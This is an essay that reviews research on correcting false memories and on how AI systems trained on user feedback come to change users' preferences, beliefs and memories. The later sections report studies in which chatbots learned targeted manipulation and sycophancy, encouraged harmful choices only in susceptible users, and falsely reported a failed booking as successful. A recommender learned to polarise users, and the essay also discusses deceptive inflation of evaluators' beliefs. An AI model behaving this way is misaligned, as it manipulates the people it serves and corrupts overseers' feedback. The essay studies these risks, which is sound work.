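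In an experiment reported by PsyPost, 92% of participants believed a label about who had written a political message, but an AI label didn't make the message less persuasive. An argument can be sound whoever wrote it, so participants weren't necessarily wrong to be persuaded. A useful label has to identify what is false, which a vague one such as "AI-enhanced" doesn't do.

### Provenance records

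A provenance record is signed data about how someone made and edited a file. When a camera that supports such records takes a photograph, it computes a short code, called a hash, from the contents of the file. It then uses a secret key to sign the hash and details such as the time and the device. An editing app can add a signed entry for each change, such as the user brightening the sky with an AI tool. Anyone can check the signatures, and if someone alters the picture without adding an entry, the hash no longer matches the file.

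The best-known standard for recording the origin of pictures and videos comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Leica built it into a camera in 2023, Google built it into the Pixel 10's camera app in 2025, and OpenAI attached these records to Sora's videos. But a missing record doesn't mean that a picture is fake, because screenshots don't carry the record over, some websites remove it from uploaded files, and pictures from older devices never had one.

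A valid record doesn't prove that a scene was genuine either, because people can stage a photograph. The larger problem for memory is that the record describes the file but doesn't change what a viewer remembers. The mother could open the record and read that she brightened the sky five years ago, but she has no reason to look while she is sure that the sun was shining.

### Warnings just before recall

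Nobody can warn a witness about a false report that they don't yet know she will read, so many warnings have to come later. Blank and Launay combined 25 papers in which researchers warned people about misinformation immediately before a memory test. Some of the papers compared people who had received a warning with people who hadn't. These are the averages:

| Answers in the memory test | No warning | Warning |
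|---|---|---|
| Original detail correct, no misinformation | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| Original detail correct, after misinformation | 51.5% | 63.3% |
| False detail accepted, no misinformation | 17.7% | 19.5% |
| False detail accepted, after misinformation | 42.3% | 28.5% |

Misinformation lowered the share of correct answers by 23 percentage points without a warning and by 8 with one. The effect on accepting false details shrank from 25 points to 9, so about a third of the effect remained on both measures. Blank and Launay also divided one odds ratio by another to estimate that 43% remained, but that figure is hard to interpret because an odds ratio of 1, not 0, means no effect.

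A small part of the narrowing came from people who had read nothing false, whose accuracy fell by 3 points after a warning. The drop could be chance, but other researchers have found that warnings can make people doubt accurate memories, which they call the tainted truth effect.

These warnings came too late to affect what people stored, so they must have changed how people searched their memory or chose their answers. In a two-choice test, a change in how people chose would be enough to explain the improvement. If the 40 people who never noticed the stop sign learned that the summary was unreliable, they would guess instead of answering "yield", and the group's accuracy would return to about 80% without anyone remembering more. But few of the studies used such tests. About 40% of the results for original details came from tests in which people had to produce the answer themselves, and warnings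 seem to have helped about as much in those tests. People seldom produce the right answer by guessing, so at least some must still have been able to recall the original detail.

Researchers found no reliable difference between warning people that an account might contain errors and warning them that it definitely did. This is useful because people outside a laboratory often don't know which details are wrong. In three of the papers, the researchers also explained why they had planted the false details, and after that no reliable misinformation effect remained. But that is only three papers, and the advantage over other warnings was borderline in a stricter analysis. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a newer analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 participants, confirms that warnings after misinformation reduce its effect.

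In most of the papers Blank and Launay reviewed, people took the memory test within 15 minutes of encountering the false details. False memories may be much harder to correct in a family that has watched the same edited clip for five summers.

### Reversing a planted childhood memory

In *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021) tested reminders that an interviewer could use without knowing what really happened. According to a University of Portsmouth announcement (2021), they recruited 52 people and, with the parents' help, suggested to each person two true events and two false ones, such as getting lost or running away. With some participants, the interviewers did little more than say the stories came from the parents. They pressed the others much harder, using guided imagery and praise for any details.

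After three interviews, the researchers tried to undo the memories. They first reminded participants that a memory can come from a photograph or a family story, and asked where their memory of each event came from. In a later session, a new interviewer explained that repeated attempts to recall something can create a false memory.

| Share with a false memory | Little suggestion | Heavy suggestion |
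|---|---|---|
| First interview | about 15% | about 25% |
| Third interview | 27% | 56% |
| After both reminders | about 15% | about 25% |

A year later, after the researchers had revealed which events were false, the rate was 5%. The reminders had less effect on memories of the true events, so participants weren't rejecting everything. Some may still have guessed which answers the researchers now wanted, and a new interviewer who didn't press them may also have lowered the rate.

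The reminders had less effect on belief. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 60% of the heavily pressed group still accepted the suggested event afterwards. This is probably because the reminders gave people a reason to distrust their mental images but not their parents.

Bücken and colleagues tested a more active version, but it did not reduce false reports. They showed 137 participants a video about false memories and had them practise telling apart what they had seen, heard about and imagined. In one exercise, people imagined a dog joining a family's walk and later said whether it had been in the video. Afterwards, 25.5% of this group made a false report about their childhood, compared with 25.2% of the 139 people who had learned about music and played Tetris instead.

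Most of these reports were false beliefs, so there were few false memories to reverse. The false event also seemed to come from participants' own earlier answers, so someone who asks where the idea came from will conclude that she reported it herself, and she has little reason to doubt her own report. A person who finds an edited clip in her own album and has forgotten the edit is in much the same position.

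### Memories that people no longer believe

Unlike these reminders, a debriefing mainly affects belief. Before the debriefing in the Irish mall study, 52% of participants believed the false event had happened but didn't remember it. Immediately afterwards, only 7% believed it. The share who said they remembered it fell only from 14% to 11%. Three days later, of the 101 people who answered a follow-up survey, 8% believed it and 6% said they remembered it.

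Greene and colleagues found that clearer memories were more likely to survive. One participant who still felt the event was real said, "it does feel like you're talking about a memory more than anything else". But about two-thirds of the people who still remembered getting lost no longer believed it had happened. The two who remembered and believed it after three days seemed to be thinking of another occasion, when they may really have been lost.

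Psychologists use the term "non-believed memory" for an event that a person still remembers but no longer believes happened. The best-known example comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who vividly remembered his nanny fighting off a man who tried to kidnap him. Years later he learned that she had made up the story, but he could still picture the attack.

Clark and colleagues showed that a debriefing can create such memories. About four hours after their 20 participants rated the actions in the doctored videos, the researchers told them which clips were fake. Average belief in the fake actions fell from 5.9 to 2.6 out of 8, about the same as for actions that nobody had suggested. Memory ratings fell less, from 5.8 to 3.7, and stayed above the 2.6 for the unsuggested actions. For a quarter of the fake actions, people rated their memory at least three points higher than their belief,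 up from 5% before the debriefing.

A few people may have repeated their high memory ratings just to be consistent with what they had said earlier that day. But they also felt they were reliving these events about as strongly as events they believed had happened, so consistency probably doesn't fully explain the ratings.

A leftover image could mislead people who later forget the correction. Greene and Murphy looked for this effect a week after debriefing the readers of their COVID-19 stories, and didn't find it. The rate of false memories had fallen from 12% to about 7%. Readers remembered the debunked stories more often than new ones, but rated them as less true and were no more inclined to act on them. The study had no comparison group that went without a debriefing, so some of the decline may have come from time or from greater suspicion of the second survey. Murphy, Ching and colleagues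 (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, also found no lasting change in beliefs or memories after debriefing viewers of their political deepfakes. These results are reassuring over days or weeks, but neither study covered the decades that an image can stay in a family album.

### Fact-checks and reputations

A convincing picture doesn't seem to make a false claim harder to correct. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) showed 212 people in the United States 20 false headlines with AI-generated images and 20 true ones with real photographs. People rated a false headline 0.36 points more believable for each extra point of realism they gave its image on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers then showed each false headline again with a notice that it was false, and average belief fell from 4.1 to 2.1. The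 realism of the image didn't predict how much people believed the headline after the correction or how well they remembered the correction a week later.

The fall in belief may overstate how well corrections work, because Guo and colleagues had asked people to base their second rating on the corrections. Someone who still believed a headline could have rated it low just to follow the instructions. The headlines were also about subjects such as animals and natural disasters, where people had little reason to resist correction.

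Corrections can have less effect on how people feel about someone. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues tested this in 2021 experiments with over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, reported in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). Petrova describes the method in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026). In the deepfake groups, Americans saw Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, appear to sympathise with the Capitol rioters, and Dutch participants saw Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appear to attack immigrants. Some viewers then read a point-by-point fact-check.

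Most viewers found the fakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but still thought less of the politicians after watching. The fact-checks lowered belief further but did not restore the politicians' reputations. Tips on spotting false news, given before the video, had almost no effect on belief or reputation.

The fact-checks may have failed because they addressed a belief that few viewers held. If hearing ugly words in Pelosi's voice was enough to make people feel worse about her, proof that she never said them wouldn't remove the cause. Petrova reports that the damage had largely faded by the end of the week, although a second viewing had deepened it among Americans. Viorela Dan's experiment, however, found that journalists' fact-checks could reduce the damage from fake videos.

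### What each measure repairs

| Measure | Belief | Recollection | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning in advance | Little or no repair | Little or no repair | Little or no repair |
| Label on the material | Partial | Unclear | Weak |
| Warning just before recall | Probably partial | Partial | Unclear |
| Reminders about sources | Weak or none | Good in one study, none in another | Unclear |
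| Debriefing about a specific event | Nearly complete | Partial, improving over days | Unclear |
| Fact-check of a deepfake | Good | Unclear | Mixed |

Whether a correction undoes an attitude probably depends on how the attitude arose. A man who avoids egg salad because he thinks it once made him sick has no reason to keep avoiding it once he learns that it didn't. The egg-salad study by Wang and colleagues gives this some support. But a person who likes a tune because she has heard it every summer has no false belief to correct.

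The mother's preference for the sunny clip could have both causes. If she values it as a true record, the grey original would be the best correction, because it would show her what the app changed and might help her remember what she saw that afternoon. If she has grown fond of the sunlight, she may look at both versions, understand the edit, and still keep playing the sunny one.

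## How a system trained on user feedback comes to change users

Suppose the mother's app suggests clips based on how often people play them. She has grown fond of the sunlight and keeps playing the edited clip, so the app suggests more brightened clips. She watches those too, and after a few summers the unedited ones look dull to her, even though nobody at the company meant to change her taste.

A system trained on user feedback changes users through a feedback loop. What the system shows a user changes her a little, so she responds differently, and training makes the system more likely to repeat whatever increased her response. The result is an induced preference shift, a change in a person's preferences caused by the system serving them.

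### Taste as something the system can change

Engineers often describe a task like this with states, actions and rewards. In each session, the action is the content the system shows, and the reward is a number such as the user's rating. The state is everything that affects what happens next, including the user's taste.

In session *t*, a user with taste θₜ sees content aₜ and gives it a rating rₜ = R(θₜ, aₜ). Her taste in the next session can also depend on both, so θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, aₜ). The system can raise her ratings by finding what she already likes and, if content changes her taste, also by changing what she likes.

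Long-run reward is a weighted sum of the ratings from all sessions, G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of later ratings. At 0 only the current session counts, and at 1 all sessions count equally.

The system can't observe taste directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he saw his friends in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Taste therefore affects the reward even when the system's data doesn't show it.

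Kasirzadeh and Evans also distinguish changing a user from tampering with a score. A recommender that makes someone more interested in politics gets more clicks, which is what its designers asked for, without altering its scoring rule.

### Ten sessions with two kinds of content

Suppose a service can show content A or content B in each of ten sessions, and users rate each session from 0 to 1. They rate A 0.6 every time, and it doesn't change them. They rate B 0.4 the first time, but it shifts their taste, and they rate it 0.9 from then on.

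Ten sessions of A earn 10 × 0.6 = 6.0, and ten sessions of B earn 0.4 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.5. A system that maximises only the next session's earnings picks A, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, while one that maximises the total picks B.

The second system doesn't need to plan far ahead, because B already leads 1.3 to 1.2 after two sessions. Over ten sessions, B leads whenever γ is above about 0.4, meaning each session's rating counts more than about 40% as much as the previous one's.

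None of this requires an intention to manipulate, or even that the system represent users' tastes. Suppose the company runs a hundred copies of the system with slightly different settings, and every month replaces the copies that earned the lowest totals with duplicates of those that earned the highest. Copies that happen to show B early will earn more, so after some months most copies will show B.

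The example doesn't show that B is bad for people, either. B might be opera, which many people learn to enjoy, or it might be outrage, and the ratings would be the same. Whether to judge the result by people's old taste or their new one is a separate question.

### When users rate what they remember

A system can also earn higher ratings by changing what users remember. Suppose content C doesn't change users' tastes, and their enjoyment of every session is 0.4. Afterwards they remember each session as a 0.8, perhaps because the app sends them a flattering video of it, so they rate it 0.8.

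| Content | First rating | Total of ten ratings | Total enjoyment at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (changes nothing) | 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| B (changes taste) | 0.4 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| C (changes memory) | 0.8 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

With B, people really do come to enjoy the content. With C they never do. Compared with A, ten sessions of C raise the ratings by 2.0 and lower enjoyment by 2.0. (Looking back fondly may be worth something too, which the table leaves out.)

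A system that doesn't plan can also pick C. If users rate the session after the memory has changed, a system that looks one session ahead picks C over A, because C scores 0.8 and A scores 0.6. If users rate it during the session, C scores only 0.4 and loses. So a company could create the incentive to pick C just by moving its survey from the end of the session to the following week.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically analyses a similar problem, in which people see only part of what a system did and rate what they believe happened. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. People say which of two results they prefer, and training then favours results of that kind. In the standard model, the chance that someone prefers result X to result Y is σ(β(G(X) − G(Y))), where G is the value of each result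 to the person, β is how reliably people pick the better one, and σ converts the scaled difference into a probability.

Lang and colleagues replace the true value of each result with the value the person expects, given what she saw. The same substitution works for memory. If β is 5, people who remember both sessions accurately prefer A to C about 73% of the time, but if they remember C as a 0.8, they prefer C just as often. Training on the answers based on the false memory would favour C, and collecting more of them would make the error more certain.

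Lang and colleagues prove that when such training settles on behaviour that is worse for people than the best available, the system must be doing at least one of two things. One is deceptive inflation, making people overestimate the results more than they otherwise would, as when an assistant hides the error messages from a failed software installation. The other is overjustification, correcting people's underestimates in a way that makes the results themselves worse, as when an assistant fills the screen with details the user didn't want to prove that it did the work.

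Content C is an example of inflation because people overestimate each session by 0.4. A holiday app would be overjustifying if it kept interrupting a pleasant walk for photographs because people who have photographs later rate the walk higher.

The proof puts almost no limits on how people form their beliefs, so it applies to faulty memory as well as to a partial view, provided that what a person remembers depends only on what they saw. But it concerns ideal training with unlimited comparisons. The accompanying experiments used synthetic raters and a few software installations, and didn't involve memory.

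### Learners that should ignore the future

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that making a system short-sighted can fail to keep it away from content B, even when nobody changes the reward. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the data it will later receive, for example by changing its users. In the paper, an incentive is hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive weren't there.

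In one of their tests, a learner can give up half a point in any round to gain a whole point in the next. The researchers set γ to 0, so the learner should never make this trade. Simple learners almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop, much like the one with the hundred copies above, which trained many learners at once and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often learned to make the trade, because learners that had made it earlier were collecting the extra point when the selection took place.

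Some learners failed the test without an outer loop. With γ still at 0, a learner using a common method called Q-learning kept giving up immediate reward for a benefit in the next round. It did this in 80% to 90% of rounds in three of the five runs that the paper shows. Q-learning estimates the average reward that follows each action. A learner that gave up reward in the last round is likely to do so again, so the benefit from the last round tends to arrive just after the same action is repeated. Q-learning counts that benefit toward the repeated action and overestimates its value.

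The same thing could happen with content B. Suppose a short-sighted system occasionally tries content at random and keeps one average rating for B across all users. New viewers rate B 0.4 and returning viewers rate it 0.9. Once more than 40% of B's ratings come from returning viewers, its average passes 0.6, and the system switches to B without planning for later ratings.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. They assumed that users who dislike what they see come back less often and, based on the illusory truth effect, that showing people articles on a topic increases their interest in it. With the outer loop, the recommender got better at predicting clicks sooner, and users' interests drifted faster and further. Below about 60% accuracy, however, the outer loop caused less drift than ordinary training, so the problem may grow as systems improve.

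Departing users can distort measurements of preference shift. After a few hundred steps, the simulated service typically had only one type of user left. Average satisfaction on a real service can likewise rise because dissatisfied people leave, even if no one's taste has changed.

### A recommender that polarised its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested a system that could plan ahead. Their simulated service made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The researchers set a rule that seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own. They based this rule on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can polarise people,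 though they simplified it greatly.

The system learned a three-stage strategy. For about the first quarter of the session, it showed a left-wing user left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed her leanings. In the second quarter it mostly showed her right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked on. It spent the second half showing her left-wing articles, which she now clicked on more often than she would have at the start. It did the reverse for right-wing users. Centrists, whom the simulation didn't allow it to polarise, got centrist articles.

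Like content B, the middle stage brings poor ratings that lead to better ones later. It is also good evidence that the system was exploiting the change in taste, not just causing it by accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans say a system exploits its influence if it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't affect taste. In that world, there would be no reason to show right-wing articles to someone already known to be left-wing.

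A much simpler recommender earned similar rewards by choosing the first ten articles at random and then sticking with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans infer that training can lead to manipulation even when a safer strategy would do about as well. They are probably right, but the simple recommender showed some opposing articles during its random phase, so some of its clicks also came from polarisation.

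### Language models trained on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) moved from toy recommenders to chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave the chatbot's replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on this feedback, then repeated the process with the new version.

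Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot learned to encourage simulated users who wanted support for taking drugs or stealing. It also learned to agree strongly with even extreme views when users asked political questions.

Another task is closest to the example of content B. Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation higher. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The researchers admit the set-up is unrealistic, but it shows a model learning to change what a user does because the change leads to higher ratings later.

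Most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the drug and theft conversations with a population in which only 2% of users would. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. In the earlier example, a system can likewise show B only to the people whose taste it shifts, and an average over all users will hardly reveal it.

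Some models wrote private reasoning before they replied. This reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and only rarely included a harmful motive. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Still, the finding fits the point about intention, since training produced the manipulation whether or not the model had anything like a wish to manipulate.

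All the users were simulated, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase. The best evidence they cite from real people is a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding answers. The models had no prior information about those evaluators, so an assistant that remembers its users would have more information to use in misleading them.

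Sycophancy in everyday chatbots looks like the same process, but researchers disagree about how much of it comes from training on feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that some of the confusion comes from the usual test, which counts how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. That number depends both on how far the objection pushes the model and on how firmly the model held its answer, and the later stages of training mainly change the firmness.

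### Social media feeds

Simulations can show what training would do if content changed people in a certain way, but finding out whether it does takes experiments with real users. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the best one on social media, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In summer 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed.

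Switching from the time-ordered feed to the algorithmic one made people's opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. At that size, a person picked at random from those who switched would be more conservative than one picked from those who didn't about 53% of the time. The share who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from 19.6% to 25.2%. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other side didn't change.

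Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing afterwards. If so, part of the algorithm's influence can continue through the accounts a user follows, even after it is turned off. This could also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only turned the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes.

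The result for switching on comes from only 1,206 people, all using a feed that isn't the default. They may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

The experiment also doesn't show that X's algorithm had learned to change opinions. The algorithm favoured posts that attract engagement, and it showed more conservative posts than the time-ordered feed did. The shift in opinions could be a by-product of that selection, even if the new opinions led to no extra clicks. To apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, we would need to know whether the feed would have looked different if opinions couldn't change, and nobody has tested this.

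The pursuit of engagement also does not determine the direction in which people change. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment with 9,386 social media users, reports that alternative rankings reduced polarisation without reducing engagement.

### Writing assistants

Writing assistants can shift users' opinions within a single task. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and their opinions in a later survey moved towards that side.

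*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* confirmed the effect in two further experiments with 2,582 people on subjects such as the death penalty. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, people moved about half a point on a five-point scale, even if they hadn't accepted the suggested text, and warnings made little difference. That is a large change for one sitting, but people were surveyed right after writing, so we don't know how long the change lasts.

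*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People who write with an AI assistant spend less time recalling ideas and more time judging and extending the ones it suggests. They may then treat those suggestions as their own ideas, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments argued for answers they had never given.

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the bias. A system trained on approval could acquire a bias if users liked the biased text. Users may well like text that departs from what they wrote. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph of opinion and then edited an AI version of it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

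### Chatbots as confidants

The longest detailed measurement of how chatbot users' preferences change comes from Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Working with OpenAI, they had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human. Overall, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on what participants had talked about.

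| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The researchers assigned topics at random, so the comparison with non-personal conversations is good evidence that personal ones caused the shift. That evidence is weakened somewhat because only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis, and the groups differed at the start. Participants also reported only what they would do, and nobody checked whom they actually turned to.

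People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose AI afterwards. If that link is causal, training a chatbot to keep people coming back would favour validation, which would in turn make people more likely to choose AI. But people who were already starting to like the chatbot may have shared more feelings for it to validate.

Shi and colleagues also ran shorter experiments in which 944 people talked about an emotional experience for five minutes, either with an AI or with a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of the AI group said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of the stranger group. The researchers present this gap as a sign that talking to an AI makes people more likely to choose one again. But judging by the group sizes, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the stranger group had wanted an AI to begin with. Most of the gap therefore arose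 because people who talked to a stranger became less inclined to choose an AI. On average, they had found the stranger less judgmental than they expected, but no more supportive.

Preferences can also change because people become better informed. People in the month-long study may simply have learned that ChatGPT was more helpful than they had thought.

Other studies of chatbot users have had mixed results. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people felt closer to a chatbot with each session, and rated it more competent and useful, whether or not it was personalised. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* found that general attitudes to chatbots stayed largely stable after five days of friendly conversation.

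*Warmth and competence in affective companion virtual humans* describes a four-week experiment in which people's pleasure in an AI that sought a relationship with them wore off, while their distress at being separated from it kept growing. This pattern would lower the reward for a system trained on users' ratings, but might raise it for one trained on how much time they spend with it.

### Has any system learned to distort memory?

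No published experiment has shown a system learning to distort people's memories because doing so raised its reward. The nearest case is a booking task that Williams and colleagues gave their chatbot. A simulated user asked for a ticket, and the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, and the user gave it a thumbs-up. When the researchers filtered such lies out of the training data, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The lie gave the user a false belief about the booking rather than a false memory. The police chatbot misled witnesses because its researchers instructed it to, and it didn't learn from the witnesses' reactions.

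There is some evidence for each step of the process. Suggestion can plant false memories, false beliefs about the past can change what people say they like, and systems can learn through training to exploit mistaken feedback. The effects are small, but a system could still learn to use them. In the pooled food experiments, a false suggestion raised liking by about 0.12 standard deviations. A company comparing two versions of a product would need roughly 1,100 ratings of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and a popular app could collect those in a day.

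Timing is a bigger obstacle. Many services ask for a rating straight away, before a memory has had time to change. If they ask months later, training has to connect the rating with something the system did long before, which is probably hard, since Williams and colleagues had trouble with just ten turns. But a company could accidentally remove this obstacle. Suppose the mother's app plays her a highlights video every December and then asks her to rate her summer. Versions of the app that brighten the video more would get higher ratings within minutes, so even a system trained only to maximize immediate ratings could learn from them.

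Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition suggests a test for this. Researchers could train one copy of such an app on users whose memories its videos can change and another on users whose memories they can't change, then see whether the first copy brightens more. This would be easy with simulated users, but the researchers would have to decide in advance how a video changes a memory, which is the most uncertain part. Running the test on real people would mean training a system to give them false memories.

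## Which preferences a system should serve when it can change them

In the ten-session example, content B earned more than content A because users came to love B. Whether B was good for them depends on whether we score it by their initial taste or their shifted one. By their initial taste, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4. Suppose that by their shifted taste, B scores 0.9 and A scores only 0.2, because A now seems dull.

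| Taste used for scoring | Ten sessions of A | Ten sessions of B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Shifted | 2.0 | 9.0 |

An instruction to "satisfy the user" therefore fits two opposite policies. A survey wouldn't help us choose, since people who had only seen A would prefer A and people who had seen B would prefer B. Better data wouldn't help either, because we already assumed in the table that we know everyone's tastes exactly.

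### A model in which people's standards can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the problem. It uses the standard states, actions and rewards, with θ standing for a person's whole cognitive state, including her tastes and the beliefs and emotions that affect how she rates things. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which gives the value she would put on action a when it takes the world from state s to state s′.

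A person can also rate sessions that she will experience after her preferences change. For example, someone who dislikes B today can have an opinion about a future in which she loves it. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The choice between A and B is one such case.

In one of their examples, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. As he is now, he rates a session with them −100 and a session without them 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he would rate a session with them 100 and a session without them −100. As with content B, a system that adds up the ratings he gives at the time does better by changing him. Over three sessions, the total is 100 if it converts him and 30 if it leaves him alone.

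Another example has the same numbers but a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she is energised she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but a formula that uses only the numbers must treat both cases the same way.

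### Eight ways to score a policy

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. The table shows how each applies to the choice between A and B, assuming A is what would happen if the system did nothing.

| Objective | How it scores sessions | Choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the user's taste at that moment | B | Rewards changing people so that they give higher ratings |
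| Final | By her taste at the end | B | Gives no weight to her earlier objections |
| Initial | By her taste at the start | A | Can lock in early tastes |
| Natural shifts | By the taste she would have had without the system | A | Gives up on helping her improve on that taste |
| Constrained real-time | By her taste at that moment, but her tastes must develop as they would without the system | A | Blocks welcome changes too |
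| Myopic | By her current taste, for the next session only | A at first | Leaves out delayed harm |
| Privileged | By one taste that the designer picks | Either | The designer has to know which taste is right |
| Pareto unambiguous desirability | Every taste she could come to have must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | A | Often allows only doing nothing |

A system scored by the user's initial preferences gains nothing by making the user easier to please. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and will pull him back if he later changes his mind. It can even push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The system encourages him, he becomes a poet, and he then hates it. The natural-shifts objective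 fails in the same way, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the system had left him alone.

The last objective in the table avoids such harm by ruling out any policy that a person would object to under any taste they could have. That includes tastes that only manipulation could produce, so the objective can rule out a policy that Bob would welcome now because he would object to it after being converted.

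Existing systems use rough versions of these objectives. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on long-run engagement come closest to the real-time objective. Chatbots trained on people's judgments of finished answers come closest to the final or the myopic objective, depending on what counts as a step. The examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would.

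### Opera, gambling and a hotel

Real changes of taste differ in ways that the labels A and B don't show. A woman might learn to love opera, or a man might recover from a gambling addiction. A hotel guest's app might send him brightened videos of a rainy week, so that he comes to remember it as sunny and wants to go back.

| Preferences used | Learning to love opera | Recovering from gambling | Wanting to return to the hotel |
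|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Reject | Reject, if his craving counts as his preference | Reject |
| Current | Reject at first, accept later | Reject at first, accept later | Accept once the memory has changed |
| Final | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Endorsed on reflection | Accept | Accept | Accept, unless he learns the facts |

The gambler starts with more than one preference. He may want to bet tonight and also want to be someone who doesn't bet. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layers that can conflict, ranging from short-term wants through practical goals to identity and values. Scoring by the deeper layers would favour recovery from the start, but someone has to decide which layers those are. Scoring by final preferences gives the right answer here for a bad reason, since a system that turned someone who had never gambled into a contented addict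 would score just as well.

Reflection helps more with gambling than with the hotel. However long the guest thinks about what matters to him in a holiday, he will still conclude that he should return to the place where he remembers sunshine. His values may be sensible and unchanged, but he is mistaken about what the week was like.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system could score outcomes by what people would want if their beliefs were correct. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls such informed preferences a partial solution. This approach works when someone's preference changes because she learns something, but much less well when her values themselves change. No fact about opera shows that the woman's new taste is more correct than her old one. Current methods for learning preferences from behaviour also can't reliably separate the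 two kinds of change. The guest's second booking gives such a method the same data whether he loved the hotel or only remembers loving it.

### Adaptive preferences and changing selves

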